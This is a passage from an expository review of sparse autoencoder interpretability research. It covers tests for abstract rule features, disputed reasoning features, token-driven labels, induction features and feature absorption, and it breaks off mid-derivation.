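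Li and Webb then checked whether these models used the rule. They averaged the activations at the third word separately for ABA and ABB examples. In a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average at that word and added the ABB average, and they did the reverse in ABB problems. A model that uses the rule should switch to the other rule's answer. The answer switched 98% of the time for models trained with words in both roles, and almost never for models trained with fixed roles.

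Models trained with fixed roles also failed when the test reversed those roles if the vocabulary had only 100 words, but not if it was larger. Ordinary text has a similar imbalance, since cats chase mice more often than mice chase cats. A feature for "the first animal chases the second" therefore also needs to be tested on "the mouse chased the cat".

Invented words provide a stronger test because they have no usual contexts. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) creates them with Wuggy, a program that matches the original word's length and its letter and sound statistics. Only content words change, while words like "the" and "of", punctuation and word order stay the same. An invented word usually takes several tokens, so the feature's activation is best read at the last one.

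A feature that fires on invented words is strong evidence of abstraction, but a feature that does not fire is ambiguous, because the model itself may fail to apply the rule to those words. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand the meaning of sentence patterns. Replacing the content words with invented ones lowered scores markedly for every pattern. A researcher should therefore check that the model can still complete or judge the pattern with invented words before concluding anything from a feature that does not fire.

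### Evidence that models hold the rule

The ABA test is only worth running on a model that represents the rule somewhere. The best evidence is still the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found by copying activations between prompts. Their two prompts swap the roles of the same words:

$$c_1 = A_1 B_1 A_1,\; A_2 B_2 A_2,\; A_3 B_3 \qquad c_2 = B_1 A_1 A_1,\; B_2 A_2 A_2,\; B_3 A_3$$

The first prompt follows ABA and the second follows ABB, but the correct answer to both is $A_3$. Yang and colleagues copied activations from the run on $c_2$ into the run on $c_1$. If a head only carries the answer token, copying its output should change nothing, because the answers are the same. If it carries the rule, the first prompt should turn into an ABB problem, with $B_3$ as its answer. With $f$ for the logits before copying and $f^*$ for the logits afterwards, the score is

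$$s = \left(f^*[B_3] - f^*[A_3]\right) - \left(f[B_3] - f[A_3]\right)$$

For example, if $A_3$ leads by 3 before copying and trails by 1 afterwards, the score is 1 − (−3) = 4.

They also ran the opposite comparison, keeping the rule the same and swapping only the last two tokens. This picked out heads in later layers, which fetch the token to be written. The early-layer rule heads worked at the last word of each example, and the middle-layer rule heads worked at the position where the model has to answer.

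The rule heads kept some trace of token identity, so Yang and colleagues tested whether it obscured the rule. They trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs on one set of tokens, then tested it on entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98% of the time, so the outputs must contain a component that represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

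Yang and colleagues repeated the search in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had significant heads of each type. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of the early rule heads. GPT-2 small is a common choice for SAE research, but we would learn little about dictionaries from failing to find an ABA feature there.

The number of examples in the prompt also matters. In Llama-3.1-70B, the early rule heads attended to the matching word more sharply in the second example than in the first. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the same mechanism in three model families and found that individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to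 88%. Some of these copies worked even between prompts with no tokens in common. "Dog cat dog" on its own may therefore be too weak a test, and it is safer to read the feature at the end of the second or a later example.

An SAE for a middle layer is a reasonable place to start, based on results from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They wrote four-word patterns such as ABBA in two vocabularies that shared no words, so that "cat dog dog cat" in one matched "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They then trained a classifier on what each layer of a Qwen3 model added to the residual stream for one vocabulary, and tested whether it could name the pattern in the other. It did best in the middle layers, at about the same depth where a second classifier, trained to name the visible token, did worse.

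These results concern attention heads and whole activation vectors, not SAE features, so a dictionary may still lack a feature for the rule. Li and Webb's averages suggest a way to check whether the rule is missing from the dictionary or from the model itself. Subtracting the average ABB activation from the average ABA activation gives a single direction. If that direction separates the patterns on new words but no feature does, the model represents the rule and the dictionary lacks a feature for it.

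### Translation as a change of every word

Translation replaces nearly every token but, unlike the use of invented words, keeps the meaning, so it suits concepts such as tense or grammatical number. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and looked for features that represent the same grammatical concept in many languages.

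One study of 23 languages trained a probe for each concept and language to recognise the concept from the model's activations. It then estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced the probe and kept the 32 most influential. To compare two languages, it divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it.

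Some overlap would appear even without a shared concept. Brinkmann and colleagues also compared the multilingual features of different concepts, such as masculine gender and singular number, and found an average overlap of 13.9%. The calculation isn't quite the same, but it gives a more realistic baseline than zero. Masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their features, probably because a single word form often marks both.

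Ablation supports the result. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, the probes' performance in Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features had almost the same effect, lowering performance to 64%. In a translation task, changing one feature often switched the tense, gender or number of the output, though this failed for some concepts and usually required an activation beyond the feature's natural range.

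This is good evidence against token-identity features, since a feature for the English word "cars" would not help with Turkish. It is weaker evidence for rules, because the feature could be detecting a class of words, such as plural nouns in any language. The sentences that Brinkmann and colleagues used for translation suggest a stricter test. "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars" both end in a plural noun, but only the first has a plural subject. At "cars", a feature for plural nouns should fire in both, while a feature that tracks whether the subject is plural should fire only in the first. Repeating the pair in several languages would also test whether the feature tracks the subject when the words change.

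Translation can also shift the meaning slightly. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares SAE features on the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts, which have different tokens but identical wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) extends the comparison to Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences. Paraphrasing a sentence altered the set of active features more than changing the script did, but less than changing the language did. The active features of a sentence and its paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.63. These results describe whole sets of features, so any particular feature may behave differently.

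A feature that fires in two languages may matter to the model's answer in only one. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) compares features for spatial reasoning across languages. The languages shared some features when features were ranked by how often they fired, but far fewer when they were ranked by their estimated effect on the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues also ranked features by effect, but mostly by their effect on probes. They noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

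### Paraphrase minus shuffle

For a loosely defined behaviour such as backtracking, a paraphrase is often the easiest way to change the words. Lin and colleagues calculate a score from it, using a method they adapted from Ma and colleagues. They take texts that activate a feature and make two new versions of each: a paraphrase of similar length, and a shuffled copy that keeps the tokens but destroys their order. An unrelated text provides a baseline. The retention of a new version is the share of the original activation, above the baseline, that survives:

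$$R(z_{\text{new}}) = \frac{z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

The score is the median retention under paraphrase minus the median retention under shuffling:

$$S = \text{med}\left(R(z_{\text{para}})\right) - \text{med}\left(R(z_{\text{shuffle}})\right)$$

Suppose that a text in which somebody backtracks with "wait" gives an activation of 8.5, an unrelated text gives 0.5, and the paraphrase leaves out "wait". If the paraphrase gives 6.5, the retention is 6.0/8.0 = 0.75. If the shuffled copy gives 2.5, the retention is 2.0/8.0 = 0.25. The score is then 0.50. Other features might give these results:

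| What the feature detects | Paraphrase | Shuffle | Retention, paraphrase | Retention, shuffle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking in any words | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The token "wait" | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Any word about mistakes | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Backtracking, but only with "wait" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues treat a negative score as evidence that the feature isn't abstract. A score near zero is harder to interpret. The last two features both score zero, but one responds to a class of words wherever they appear, while the other responds only when both the rule and a particular token are present. Reporting the two retentions separately distinguishes these two features.

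Features that stay active when the words are shuffled may be common. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that shuffling the word order barely changed which features its method selected in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, or how they activated. A feature that ignores word order can also stay active under paraphrase, so high retention under paraphrase isn't enough to show that a feature encodes a rule.

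The score also works only for rules that a paraphrase preserves and shuffling destroys. A feature for "some word occurs twice" is abstract, but shuffling preserves every repetition, and a paraphrase may remove one by using a synonym. Such a feature could score −1, the same as a detector for "wait". The grid of word pairs is a much better test for repetition rules.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) replaces the shuffled copy with a paraphrase of a different text. It measures how often the feature keeps firing on the true paraphrase, then subtracts how often it fires on the other one. This control catches features that fire on almost everything, but a word-class feature would still pass, so the two controls work best together.

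### Faults in the texts

A paraphrase can accidentally change whether a text follows the rule. "Wait, I skipped a row, so I must redo the sum" backtracks, but "The first total was wrong because of a skipped row" only reports a mistake. A true backtracking feature should not activate on the second sentence, but the score would penalize it for that. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* used GPT-4o to generate paraphrases, and a person reviewed every pair for preserved meaning. When testing for a rule, the reviewer should check specifically whether the text still backtracks, without seeing the activations.

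Inputs can also contain cues that their designers overlooked. Visser and colleagues note that in the original infant experiment, the consonants in the ABA sequences happened to alternate between voiced and unvoiced, as "d" and "t" do, so an infant could have learned the sounds without learning the pattern. Marcus and colleagues ran a second experiment to remove this cue. *CxMP* warns of a similar weakness in invented words, which may share letters with the words they replace.

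Longer texts can be checked with a simple classifier trained only on word counts. If it can separate the texts with the rule from those without it, some cue remains in the words. For example, "wrong" might appear in every text that backtracks and in no other, and the feature might respond only to that word. Because the presence of "wait" would make no difference, the means could be 8, 8, 0 and 0, the same as for a perfectly abstract feature. The classifier would detect the difference in how often "wrong" appears. It can't do better than chance on the ABA and ABB texts, because each pair of texts contains the same words.

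Sentences that break a rule are usually rarer in training data than sentences that follow it, so a feature that seems to detect the rule may only detect familiar language. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this problem with its own comparison of ordinary grammar and artificial rules based on word position. When invented words made both kinds of sentence unfamiliar, models still did better on ordinary grammar, but by a smaller margin, so familiarity probably explained part of the original difference. A researcher can check for the same problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to texts with and without the rule.

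The last fault is choosing the cutoff or the feature after seeing the results. Many tests count a feature as firing when its activation exceeds a cutoff, and choosing that cutoff afterwards can produce almost any conclusion. Suppose a feature's activations are 1.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 on four texts with the rule, and 0.9, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 on four without it. With a cutoff of 1.5, it fires on three texts of each kind. With a cutoff of 2.05, it fires on two texts with the rule and none without it. *One Language, Two Scripts* uses a cutoff of 0.1 for every model and layer, and *Beyond Token Scale* keeps the same features and cutoffs for all its control texts, including versions without the cue words. Choosing the feature in advance matters as much as choosing the cutoff in advance, because a feature picked for its score on one set of texts will usually score lower on new ones.

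## Reasoning features that turned out to follow wording

The best-documented dispute over an abstract label concerns reasoning. Before answering, some recent models write a long chain of thought in which they doubt a step, try another method or go back. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 SAE features behind this behaviour. Ma and colleagues then tested features they had selected by a related method and found that none met their definition of a reasoning feature.

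### Selecting features by the words near them

To build their initial word list, Galichin and colleagues compared how often each word appears in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that were much more common in the reasoning, removed those that are frequent in books, and chose ten of the rest by hand. Their institute, AIRI, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words.

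They then scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model. Let $\mu(i, R)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ near one of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, and $\mu(i, \neg R)$ its average everywhere else. The score, which they call ReasonScore, is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu(i, \neg R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, \neg R)}$$

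The first fraction is the feature's share of all activation near the words, and the last is its share elsewhere. $H_i$ is an entropy that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature has 0.2% of the activation near the words and 0.05% elsewhere:

| The feature fires near | $H_i$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|
| All ten words equally | 1 | 0.0015 |
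| Two of the words equally | 0.30 | 0.0004 |
| Only "wait" | 0 | −0.0005 |

The entropy term therefore excludes detectors for a single word, but not a detector for hesitant words in general. Tracking hesitation expressed through other words doesn't raise a feature's score.

Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 features with the highest scores and read text on which each one fired. They judged that 46 of the features matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. One condition for a match was that the concept be reliably present whenever the feature fired. But the text came from the same collection of reasoning traces that they had used for scoring, where doubt and checking are so common that a feature that detects only particular words could easily meet this condition.

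### What happened when they amplified the features

Their stronger evidence comes from steering. While the model wrote its answers, they added the feature's decoder direction, scaled by twice the feature's maximum activation, to the residual stream. They first tested all 46 features this way on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 lowered it by at most two points or left it unchanged, and eight lowered it by up to four.

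They took the nine best features, and one that shortened the model's reasoning, to two harder benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. The table gives accuracy, based on a majority vote over four answers, and the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
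|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 3942 (shorter reasoning) | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 46.5% | 6.7 |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain features prolongs the model's thinking and is associated with better results. The gains are small given how few questions they represent. On AIME 2024, the largest gain is four of the 30 problems, and the others in the table are one problem each. Every comparison also uses the same baseline, so a baseline score that was slightly low by chance would make all the features look helpful. The MATH-500 gains are the least reliable, because the nine features were chosen for their results on that benchmark.

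Even a real gain in scores would not show that a feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking marker with "wait" raised its scores. A feature that only makes words like "wait" more likely could help in the same way. That explanation fits feature 4395, which lengthened the reasoning, better than feature 61104, which gave the largest gain on AIME but slightly shortened it.

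Another experiment by Galichin and colleagues is harder to explain by wording alone. They trained an SAE using the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ordinary text. They then continued its training with reasoning traces, with the reasoning model, or with both. They counted each of the 46 features as present if the SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. None was present at the start, and none appeared with the reasoning model and ordinary text. With the base model and reasoning traces, 4% appeared. With both the reasoning model and the traces, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which change came first.

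The traces contain "wait" and "maybe" whichever model processes them, so features that only detect these words should have appeared with the base model too. Their absence is evidence that most of the 46 features depend on something the reasoning model learned, though that could still be a habitual phrase. Galichin and colleagues also acknowledge that further training may rotate a feature's direction, so the 0.7 cutoff could miss a feature that the base model already had.

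### Selecting features by contrast

Ma and colleagues chose their features in a more common way, by comparing reasoning with other text. Related work compares two ways of prompting a model. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, for example, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave Pythia models school mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought, then swapped features from one run into the other.

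For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, which they call a configuration, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts of reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each up to 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every excerpt and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

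The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so they separated the two kinds of text.

Ma and colleagues define a reasoning feature by three criteria, and each stage of the study addresses one of them. The contrast finds features that may meet the first criterion, which also requires a feature to fire on reasoning across many domains. Token injection then tests how these features respond to typical phrases, and a search for counterexamples tests how they respond to rewording.

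The candidate features already look doubtful on the first criterion. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both reasoning datasets, one of mathematics problems and the other of general questions. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for a given layer were on both datasets' lists.

### Injecting the favourite tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, pairs and triples on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text. They inserted three tokens, two pairs or one triple into general text in eight ways. In some, they placed tokens at the start, spread them through the text or replaced existing words with them. In others, they kept a token together with the words that usually precede it. They then calculated $d$ again, this time between 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified the feature by the largest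 of the eight effects.

The next table adds up their 14 main configurations, which have 1,400 candidates in total. The third column shows how often a text with insertions would activate the feature more than a text without them, if the activations followed normal curves of equal width:

| Class | Effect $d$ | Injected text scores higher | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% of the time or more | 44% |
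| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Less than 56% | 26% |

The headline range of 45% to 90% combines the first three classes. It includes features that respond more strongly to an injected text than to an untouched one only slightly more than half the time. The strictest class alone accounts for 23% to 66%.

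The headline range covers only the main 14 of the study's 22 configurations. The other eight use three more models and two other ways of ranking features, and their combined shares range from 43% to 96%. The strength of the effect differs greatly between models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1% to 2% of candidates reached the strictest class.

Even after choosing the best of eight results, chance would produce an effect of 0.2 for fewer than 1% of features, because with 500 texts in each group that effect is about three standard errors from zero. Ma and colleagues report no control with random tokens, which is a more serious gap. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, placing tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for 70% of the features, and unrelated tokens in the same place might also have raised some activations.

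They do report how activations in that configuration compare with those on real reasoning:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 417 | 26 |
| General text with injected tokens | 550 | 69 |
| Reasoning text | 558 | 144 |

Injecting the tokens closes 94% of the gap in activation between general text and reasoning when measured by the mean, but only 36% when measured by the median. A few features with very large activations dominate the mean, so the injected tokens reproduce only part of a typical feature's response.

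Token concentration, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, also predicted the effect of injection poorly. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 17, candidates from the mathematics dataset had an average concentration of 0.40, the lowest of any main configuration, but 90% of them responded to injection. Candidates from the general questions had a concentration of 0.64, and 79% responded.

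A feature that responds to either the rule or the cue words would also count as token-driven. Before calling a feature lexical, a researcher therefore needs to know that it does not activate when the reasoning stays the same but the wording changes.

### Searching for counterexamples

The last stage looked for such cases among the context-dependent features. In each main configuration, Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them, 248 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's favourite tokens, some reasoning excerpts that activated it strongly, and its activation on each token of those excerpts. It proposed what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text to challenge the idea that the feature detects reasoning:

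- **Candidate false positives** contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning. One succeeds if it brings the feature above half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts.
- **Candidate false negatives** are paraphrases of the excerpts that activated the feature most. They keep the reasoning but change the vocabulary, grammar or style. One succeeds if the feature's activation stays below 5% of that same maximum.

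For a feature with a maximum activation of 800, a false positive has to exceed 400 and a false negative has to stay below 40. Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had succeeded. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

It classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for the 126 features from the other eight configurations. The counterexamples were usually easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features. Of these, 75% needed one or two rounds, and three features reached the limit of ten.

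### The feature for "First, I need to"

Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B was among the top 100 features for the general-questions dataset, and injected tokens had little effect on it. The excerpts that activated it most included one about counting a girl's marbles and one about sharing cookies among friends. From these excerpts, Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the word "I".

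The printed counterexamples fill three of the four cells in the design that crosses a rule with a cue:

| | With "First, I need to" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Works through a problem | Counting the marbles: about 677 | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally": below 5% of the maximum |
| Does not | "First, I need to wipe the table": about 677 | Not reported |

The paraphrase about marbles then adds 7 and 2, so it contains the same reasoning as the original. The feature doesn't activate on the paraphrase, which is good evidence that it doesn't detect reasoning in general.

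The three printed false positives are weaker evidence than they look, because they amount to one counterexample. A language model reads from left to right, so a feature that fires on "I" can depend on "First," but not on "need to". All three examples begin with "First, I need to", so the input is the same up to the token where the feature fires, and the activation has to be the same too. Nothing in that shared text shows whether a sum or a dirty table will follow. A fairer test would put the table first, as in "The table is covered in crumbs. First, I need to wipe it."

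The feature's description is probably too long for the same reason. "First, I unlocked the door" should activate the feature just as strongly. If it does not, the feature must fire later than Gemini estimated.

Feature 4010 might also detect the announcement of a plan, which would be more abstract than a phrase. Its printed paraphrases can't rule this out, because none of them has a speaker using different words to announce what to do first. Gemini described feature 3810, from the same dictionary, in similar terms, but that feature did not activate on a paraphrase that begins "First, we have to retrieve the main formula". The paraphrase still announces a plan and changes only the wording, so wording clearly matters for feature 3810.

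Other verdicts depend on what counts as reasoning. Gemini described feature 14872 as first-person planning on any subject. One of its false positives is about working out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated by looking up the recommended pressure, which many people would call practical reasoning. That example is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't encode reasoning, but its failure to activate on a division problem in impersonal language still counts against it.

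For three of the 20 features in this configuration, the printed false positives have asterisks around the suspected trigger words. If the asterisks were also in the model's input, they could have contributed to the activation.

### How much follows from zero in 248

The search shows that exceptions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A feature that reacts wrongly to only 10% of the false-positive candidates would still produce three successes over ten rounds 89% of the time. Most searches finished quickly, which suggests that the real features erred more often than that, but Gemini designed its texts to cause errors, so the error rate on them can't be applied to ordinary text.

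Ma and colleagues also did not run the procedure on a feature already known to be abstract. Without that positive control, it is unclear whether any feature could pass. Good candidates would be the features for grammatical number and gender that Brinkmann and colleagues found in many languages, with the procedure adapted to test for those concepts instead of reasoning. If most of them also failed, the failure of the reasoning features would more likely reflect a problem with the test than a lack of abstraction in the features.

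How Ma and colleagues selected candidates also limits their conclusion. Besides ranking features by $d$, they required an AUC of at least 0.6, where AUC is the probability that a reasoning excerpt activates the feature more than a non-reasoning text does, with ties counting half. Suppose a feature fires at the same strength on every excerpt that backtracks and never fires otherwise. If 5% of the reasoning excerpts backtrack, its $d$ is 0.32 and its AUC is 0.525, which is too low for it to become a candidate. It would need to fire on 20% of the excerpts to reach an AUC of 0.6. The study could therefore have missed features for specific kinds of reasoning, even entirely abstract ones.

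The study also doesn't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. It includes their SAE, on the same layer of the same DeepSeek model, and none of the 40 features examined there passed. But Ma and colleagues selected those features by a contrastive method, not by ReasonScore, and don't report how many of the 46 were among them. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to run the injection and paraphrase tests on the 46 features. Galichin and colleagues finished their conference paper before Ma and colleagues released theirs, so it contains no reply. Galichin and colleagues concede that their ten words may miss some patterns of reasoning, and that they couldn't confidently interpret the other 154 candidates.

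Ma and colleagues limit their claim to single features chosen by contrast, so it doesn't rule out reasoning spread over many features. They say their results don't show that SAEs can't represent reasoning, and they recommend treating a contrast as a hypothesis that needs further tests.

Their steering results need a different reading from the one they give. They amplified the top three features for the mathematics dataset in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, again at twice the maximum activation:

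| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is true only of feature 578. A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. Random guessing on questions with four options would score 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. This suggests steering at that strength damaged the model. It is not evidence that the features are unimportant, and it doesn't show whether they respond to reasoning or to words.

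### Lexical features behind other labels

Labels for much simpler concepts can fail in the same way. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated parts of Templeton and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs. They compared the labels of several features with the texts that activate them:

| Label | Layer | What activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
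| References to coffee | 29 | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "Morocco" and related concepts | 18 | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 18 | Words for coffee in English, German and Japanese |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | Tokens after "cup of" or "drank", including in "drank poison" |

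Steering supported the lexical reading of the "coffee" feature. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued by writing about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model kept to the same subject but avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket", as we would expect if the feature represents "coff". Suppressing the "exposure" feature likewise removed that word from a passage about camera settings.

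These chosen examples can't show how often labels fail, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. The fourth feature shows that some labels are accurate, since no single token could explain its activation in three languages. But it still encodes a class of words and involves no relation between them.

Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee with slightly different emphases, such as café culture or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label. Only two of the five features responded most strongly to the terms written for their own label. Even when a label names the right general subject, its finer distinctions may therefore mean little.

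The forum post *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to adjust its personality to numbers in its instructions. At the position of the number, several features closely followed the value for neuroticism, with correlations of up to about 0.9. The author suggests that such a feature, though easily labelled "neuroticism", may encode the visible number and play no part in producing the behaviour. Describing the same personality in words, without a number, would help to distinguish a feature for the trait from one for the number.

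The drinks feature in the table has the opposite problem, because its label is more lexical than the feature. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on "coffee" alone. It may track the relation between drinking and what someone drinks, or only follow two familiar phrases. Testing sentences with "sipped", "swallowed" or "a flask of" would help distinguish these possibilities, as would "the cup of the bra", which contains "cup of" without referring to a drink.

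## Rules divided among token-specific features

A dictionary can divide a rule among several features, each of which responds to the rule only with a different set of words. Any one of these features looks lexical when a researcher tests it alone, but its failure to respond with other words is weak evidence that the dictionary or the model lacks the rule.

### One induction feature per token

Induction is the rule of predicting B after A if the text already contains "A B". For example, if "black" and "board" are separate tokens and "blackboard" has appeared once in a text, a later "black" makes "board" more likely. The rule works for any A and B. Attention heads that follow it, called induction heads, apply it even to random tokens.

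Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. In a two-layer model, they found a feature for induction of "board", which fires on any token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text.

They searched a million tokens of text for places where this pattern occurred but the feature did not activate, and read all 68 they found. In each case "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token. They also ablated the feature, and 82% of the resulting rise in prediction loss came from places where "board" was the next token.

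This is a token-specific rule feature, but the screens described earlier would miss it. It fires on many different tokens, so its token concentration is probably low. It is specific to "board", which is the token it predicts rather than one it fires on.

Kissane and colleagues then looked for similar features. Their SAE reads all the heads in a layer side by side, so each decoder direction $d_i$ consists of one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head. The share of a feature that belongs to head $k$ is

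$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For 586 more features, an induction head had a share of at least 0.6. Kissane and colleagues took the token that each feature promotes most and sampled 200 texts containing it. A feature had to stay silent the first time a pair ending in that token appeared, then fire on the first token of the pair when it came back. The first condition excludes a plain detector for "black", which would fire both times. A feature passed if it fired in more than 60% of the places where it should:

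| Group | Features tested | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head's share at least 0.6 | 586 | 450 | 77% |
| Control, induction head's share below 0.1 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

The family makes up about 5% of the features that ever fire. Kissane and colleagues call the search a crude proof of concept, probably with many false positives and false negatives, but the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. They add that if many rules need one feature per vocabulary token, larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries.

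This may result from what the head outputs rather than from a flaw in the SAE. An induction head's output has to indicate which token comes next, so it must differ for "board" and "card". The general part of the rule lies in how the head determines where to attend, and an SAE trained on the head's output has no direct access to that computation. The "board" feature therefore doesn't show that the model has only memorised facts about "board".

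### Why a feature for S is silent on "short"

In other cases the dictionary has a general feature, but it fails to activate on some tokens that fit the rule. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this with a spelling task in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The prompt gives the first letters of a few words and asks for the first letter of another. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations at that word's position, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

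A first letter is a property of a token, so first-letter features encode classes of tokens rather than relations. The task is useful because every word's first letter is known, so researchers can count the words a feature misses.

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires:

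$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Feature 6510 does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead, and it also fires on variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085 also supplies the missing information about S. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. For example, if feature 6510 had an activation of 10 on an ordinary S word, it would contribute 10 × 0.6 = 6 along the probe's direction, and feature 1085 with an activation of 50 on "short" would contribute the same amount, 50 × 0.12 = 6.

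Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

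They call this feature absorption, and they prove that the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Every "short" starts with S, so the input is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on other S words. Now take two SAE features whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

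On other S words, the activations are 1 and 0. On "short", they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

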